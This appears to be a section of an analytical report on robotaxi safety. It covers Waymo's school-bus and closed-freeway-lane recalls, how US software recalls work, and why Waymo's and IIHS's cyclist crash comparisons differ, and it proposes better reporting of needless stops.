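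Waymo's correction for school buses took less time. The first known incident, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such incidents identified the cause, and on 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction outside the usual schedule. After what Waymo called "successful validation" in its filing, it installed the correction in stages from 5 to 17 November in all 3,067 affected cars. The filing doesn't include the number of trials, the pass mark or the share of the fleet at each stage.

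Those 12 days included two weekends, when few school buses run. Releasing the correction quickly was still reasonable, because every day of delay left the faulty version on the road, but it gave Waymo little time to find out how well the correction worked.

The school district in Austin told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the correction had reached every car (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district said Waymo refused.

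Outside reports are valuable because a car's own monitoring can have the same fault it is supposed to detect. If the software wrongly classifies passing a bus as correct, it may not flag the error.

### Did the school-bus correction work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency knew of had happened after 17 November 2025, when the last car received the correction. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the investigation covered 2,895 cars.

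This shows that the correction didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about nine weeks, and almost a year passed between the correction and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. A proper comparison needs the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

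Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but citations undercount mistakes. The September 2025 incident that Waymo discovered on its own led to no citation. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so fewer citations would be expected then.

Some of the incidents may also have had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six cases in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release can't have come from the fault Waymo described, and correcting that fault would not have prevented similar cases.

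### What a US software recall requires

Under American law, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners. This applies even if the manufacturer has already corrected the defect, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo's cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. The company had corrected the software in all 1,212 cars by the end of 2024, months before the recall. Like bicycles, these barriers are hard to detect partly because they are thin and barely move.

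The manufacturer also has to describe its remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter about another Waymo recall, NHTSA demanded an amended report because the company had not yet described one. After the recall, the manufacturer has to file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

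Neither letter asks for test results or mentions any testing. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects. A recall therefore makes the defect and the remedy public, but the company does not have to publish evidence that the remedy works.

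NHTSA's recall staff would struggle to repeat every test. In 2024 they processed 1,073 new recalls, which covered more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. They also oversee the completion rate, the share of affected vehicles that have received the remedy. A 2018 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight*, criticised this oversight. According to a summary by Safe Home Alabama, *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*, NHTSA had the authority to verify completion rates but didn't use it.

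Recall completion rates are a poor measure of whether a correction worked in a fleet that one company owns and updates over the air. Waymo's school-bus recall was 100% complete before the company filed it, but the incidents continued.

NHTSA can investigate a recall remedy by opening a recall query, but it usually needs evidence first that the remedy has failed. In October 2026 it opened one into a Ford software update meant to stop rear-view cameras from freezing, after five owners complained that theirs still froze. With a robotaxi, the evidence may have to come from cyclists, schools or police officers, who can't tell which software version a car is running.

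### Waymo's closed-lane recalls

In 2026, Waymo recalled its software twice because cars had driven into closed freeway lanes. No cyclist was involved, but the filings show what can happen when a company restricts its cars, installs a correction and then lifts the restriction. The dates up to July come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended on 2 July. Rivers gives the incident counts from the November filing.

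| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving |
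| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall without a finished remedy |

The amended version of Waymo's report to NHTSA shows that the final remedy for the June recall was in every driverless car about three months before the first of the October incidents. In the original version, submitted on 17 June, Waymo only outlined the remedy and promised an update once it was in use.

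Waymo had traced the spring incidents to two possible faults. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software recognised construction zones better, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

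The recurrence has several possible explanations. Waymo may have tested the correction on scenes too similar to those of April and May. A later release may have undone part of it, as the August 2025 release did with the correction for school buses. Or the software may have improved while the cars met many more closures. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company expanded its service area in California in August. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, we can't tell from eleven incidents which explanation is right.

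An interim restriction is the most dependable remedy while it lasts, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the fault in its software. But the restriction has to apply everywhere the fault matters. After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. The May incidents happened in another region, and it is unclear from the filing whether the April measures applied there.

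A restriction based on weather is harder to set correctly. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had limited where and when its cars drove to avoid flooded roads. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A similar restriction would hardly be practical for track stands, since a cyclist may balance on a stopped bike at any junction.

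California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can withdraw a company's permission to operate driverless cars, which a federal recall doesn't do. It withdrew Waymo's permission for freeways after three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles the next day, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV said the construction-zone incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

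Before the ban ends, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, and the DMV will review it. The news reports don't mention a required number of trials or a test by the DMV itself. By the rule of three, even showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 different closures without a mistake.

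Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can stop a car from entering a closed lane, but once one takes over, the recording no longer shows what the software would have done. Engineers then have to simulate the next few seconds, including how the road workers and other drivers would have reacted.

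## How often do cars still misjudge cyclists, and what can the public data show?

There is no public count of how often robotaxis misjudge cyclists. The nearest substitute is the number of crashes that injure a cyclist. Waymo reports nine of these in 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. That number is low, but it includes only errors that end in an injury, so it leaves out cases like the car that kept stopping for Tatum in Austin.

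### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its nine crashes with the 65 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 86%. It counts crashes regardless of fault and marks the difference as statistically significant. But nine is a small count, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from 74% to 94%. In 2025, after 56.7 million miles, Waymo had reported a reduction of 82%.

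Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo also divides the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number would fall from 65 to about 44, and Waymo's count of nine would still be 80% lower. The 32% is a national average for all injury crashes, so the share for cyclists may differ.

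Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched one of its cars. This matches police records, which don't list untouched vehicles, but it leaves out crashes in which a cyclist swerves to avoid the car and falls.

### An independent study with a different result

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the companies' written accounts and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

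In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. But they had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. A Waymo spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirmed the company's earlier analyses, which is fair for crashes overall but not for crashes with cyclists.

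Waymo's 2025 analysis found 82% fewer cyclist crashes than its benchmark, while the IIHS study found 19% more than its own, even though Waymo's 56.7 million miles include nearly all the driving that IIHS studied. Much of the gap comes from the difference between the two benchmarks. The table applies each benchmark to both distances.

| | Human cyclist crashes per million miles | In 50 million miles | In 271.3 million miles |
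|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, IIHS benchmark | 0.05 | 2.5 | 14 |
| Expected, Waymo benchmark | 0.24 | 12 | 65 |
| Recorded for Waymo | | 3 | 9 |

The comparison is rough because the three crashes found by IIHS are ones that someone might have reported to the police, while Waymo's nine are crashes with a reported injury. Even so, the choice of benchmark clearly matters more than the counts. The three IIHS crashes are 75% fewer than expected under Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's nine are about a third fewer than expected under the IIHS benchmark, which could be due to chance.

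Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in the nearly fivefold difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself. IIHS also pooled the human mileage of all four regions, and San Francisco accounted for 12% of those miles but 32% of Waymo's. A driver on a wide suburban road probably passes fewer cyclists per mile than one in a city centre, so Waymo's local weighting suits this question better, even though the company has an interest in the answer.

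The number of cyclists each driver passed would be a better denominator than miles, but neither study had it. These crashes are also so rare that if Waymo's cars had exactly half the human rate on the IIHS benchmark, they would need to drive roughly 320 million miles before the difference became statistically significant.

### What NHTSA's crash reports contain

Both comparisons rely on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. IIHS calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. NHTSA's first data release, in 2022, listed 130 crashes of cars with automated driving systems. Eleven of them involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

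Teoh and colleagues studied 736 crashes through the end of 2024, 20 of which involved a cyclist. They judged five of the 20 serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. In three of those five, the automated car was the main contributor or may have been, compared with 23 of 159 for all crashes of that severity. If cyclist crashes were like the rest, three or more out of five would occur only about 2% of the time. But the researchers sorted crashes into 13 types, so one type could easily stand out by chance.

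Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes. Only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so outsiders can't calculate one for Zoox or Tesla. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't cover crashes on Chinese roads.

Older comparisons add little. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found no dramatic difference in how often human drivers, supervised test cars and Cruise's driverless service crashed with vulnerable road users in San Francisco. But Cruise's service had covered only about a quarter of a million miles, far too few to measure such a rare event. Collisions with cyclists also fell under "Multiple Vehicle Collision" in the study's data, so readers could not pick them out by category.

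Changes in the reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop must come from the minimum damage thresholds NHTSA introduced in June 2025, which exclude many scrapes that companies would have had to report in 2023.

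Readers who want to know what caused a crash depend on a short account written by the company. For example, a Waymo report from Atlanta in October 2026, reposted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes how the car turned left into a one-way street and stopped for a pickup coming the wrong way, and how the pickup's trailer then scraped the car's side. The account covers movements, contact, damage and injuries, but not how the software classified the pickup, what speed it estimated or where it expected the trailer to go. A reader therefore can't tell whether the software misjudged anything.

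These accounts also omit simpler facts. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to code the accounts of crashes reported between 2021 and 2026, then compared the results with the data fields that companies fill in separately. Airbags deployed in 112 crashes, but at least 20 of the written accounts didn't mention it. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model reached that conclusion from the text in only seven. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their accounts.

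NHTSA's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes by how the vehicles were moving and what kind of crash followed. These categories can show that a cyclist was hit during a right turn, but not whether the car misclassified the cyclist or wrongly predicted the cyclist's movement.

### Why crash rates miss needless stops

Suppose Waymo's cars met a cyclist waiting at a junction once every 1,000 miles and stopped needlessly for one in ten. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have made about 27,000 needless stops. If none of these stops hurt anyone, the number of cyclist injury crashes would still be nine, even if engineers then corrected nine-tenths of the errors, so neither the problem nor the improvement would show up in the crash rate.

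Crash data can indirectly show how dangerous such stops are. If robotaxis often braked without good reason, drivers behind should run into them more often. Teoh and colleagues found that drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. Needless braking is therefore unlikely to cause many rear-end crashes. The comparison doesn't measure how often a driver or cyclist behind braked sharply and stopped in time.

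Other figures are harder to interpret. When two vehicles travelling the same way sideswiped each other, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Some of those driverless cars may have hesitated until an impatient driver squeezed past, but others may have stopped for a passenger or a red light.

A crash in Denver in August 2026 shows how hard it is to judge these stops from outside the car. According to CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*, a Waymo car stopped in its lane where there was no signal, stop sign or marked crosswalk. The van behind stopped in time, but another car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. The van driver saw nobody crossing. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting on the kerb and crossed afterwards. If so,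 the stop was correct and the van driver missed the pedestrian, but checking this would require the car's recording.

### Cruise's unexpected braking

A federal investigation of Cruise provides rare data on hard braking that mostly caused no crash. NHTSA opened it in December 2022, after three reports of other vehicles hitting Cruise cars that had braked hard. Smart Cities Dive reported that the cars could brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind. The investigators analysed 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's software and concluded that the unexpected braking had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these involved a vulnerable road user and caused injuries.

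That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. The car may have had good reason to brake in many of those events, so the ratio isn't an error rate. But anyone relying on crash reports alone would have had ten cases to examine instead of several thousand.

The injuries also show that a needless stop can harm cyclists. Suppose a cyclist is riding 5 m behind a car, both at 25 km/h, and the car brakes at 7 m/s², stopping in 3.4 m. If the cyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², she needs almost 13 m to stop but has only 8.4 m, so she hits the car at about 22 km/h.

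Cruise changed its perception, prediction and planning software, so the list of changes doesn't show where the original fault was. Cruise finished the updates by May 2024, showed NHTSA documents and videos of the results, and recalled all 1,194 of its cars that August at the agency's request. NHTSA then closed the investigation. The news report doesn't include braking rates from before and after the updates.

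### Complaints from California cyclists

In 2024, The Washington Post analysed nearly 200 complaints about self-driving cars sent to the California DMV (analysis quoted in Slashdot's *Cyclists Can't Decide Whether To Fear Or Love Self-Driving Cars*). About 60% were about Cruise, and most of the rest were about Waymo. Roughly a third described erratic or reckless driving, and another third described near misses with pedestrians. Only 17 involved cyclists or bicycle lanes, but the Post's interviews suggested that cyclists report only a fraction of their bad experiences.

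In one complaint, a cyclist wrote that he crashed and broke his elbow in April 2023 after a Waymo car edged into a crosswalk and confused him. In another, from August 2023, a rider wrote that a Cruise car "clearly didn't react or see me" when it cut across in a right turn, and described flipping over the bicycle while trying to stop.

Neither description mentions contact with the car. If there was none, Waymo's comparison would leave out a crash like the first one, even though the rider broke an elbow. The riders' accounts of their injuries are more reliable than their explanations of why the crashes happened. A cyclist can tell that a car didn't yield, but not whether the software failed to detect her, misjudged her speed or predicted that she would stop.

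The complaints can't show how often cars misjudge cyclists, because they came from people who chose to write and nobody counted the uneventful encounters. They are also out of date, because Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023 and Waymo has replaced its software many times since.

### Cyclist incidents in 2025 and 2026

No published investigation appears to have traced a 2025 or 2026 crash between a cyclist and a robotaxi to an error in how the car classified the cyclist, measured their motion or predicted their path. This applies to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators. Zoox's May 2025 recall over a scooter collision dealt with what the car did after the impact. In Arizona the same year, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo car, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault.

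Waymo publishes the NHTSA report number of every crash in its comparison, so anyone can look up the ones involving cyclists. Those reports contain the company's account of how the car and the cyclist moved and made contact. The NTSB is investigating the Santa Monica crash and may explain it more fully, as it did the Tempe crash. But the board investigates few crashes, and the Santa Monica crash involved a child on foot rather than a cyclist.

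### Total injuries or particular failures?

Waymo argues that the most important measure is how many people get hurt. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also warns that dividing its miles into smaller categories leaves too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted in Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by a viral video or an isolated incident.

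Nearly half of Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside to hurt, which biases overall estimates of whether robotaxis reduce injuries. The cyclist figures largely avoid this problem because the cyclist is outside the car.

Christopher White, director of San Francisco's bicycle coalition, told the Post that companies that promote their cars as much safer than human drivers must live up to that promise. Several riders said the cars should receive extra scrutiny even if they prove safer. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a service "safe", because the average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones.

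Self-driving cars can have fewer cyclist crashes overall and still do worse than human drivers in one situation, as an invented breakdown of Waymo's figures shows. Suppose human drivers would have caused one of the 65 expected crashes by hitting someone walking a bicycle, and Waymo's cars caused five of their nine that way. Waymo's cars would still have 86% fewer cyclist crashes in total, but five times as many involving people walking bicycles. The fault would persist until someone examined those five crashes together.

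To find such a fault before it hurts people, companies could report how often their cars meet cyclists who are waiting, riding up from behind or walking a bicycle, and how often the cars then brake hard or stop needlessly. For each crash, they could add the class, speed and path that the car predicted for the other road user in the last few seconds. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) sets a partial precedent by including simulated collisions as well as real ones. It lists three cases, two of them simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a stopped Waymo car.

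IIHS has asked NHTSA for standard mileage reports, clearer crash categories and limits on redaction. These changes would make crash rates more accurate, but the data would still leave out needless stops. If companies reported those stops, each would have to decide which ones were needless, and a company that searched its recordings thoroughly would report more than one that hardly looked. The counts would therefore need a common definition and an outside auditor with access to a random sample of the recordings.
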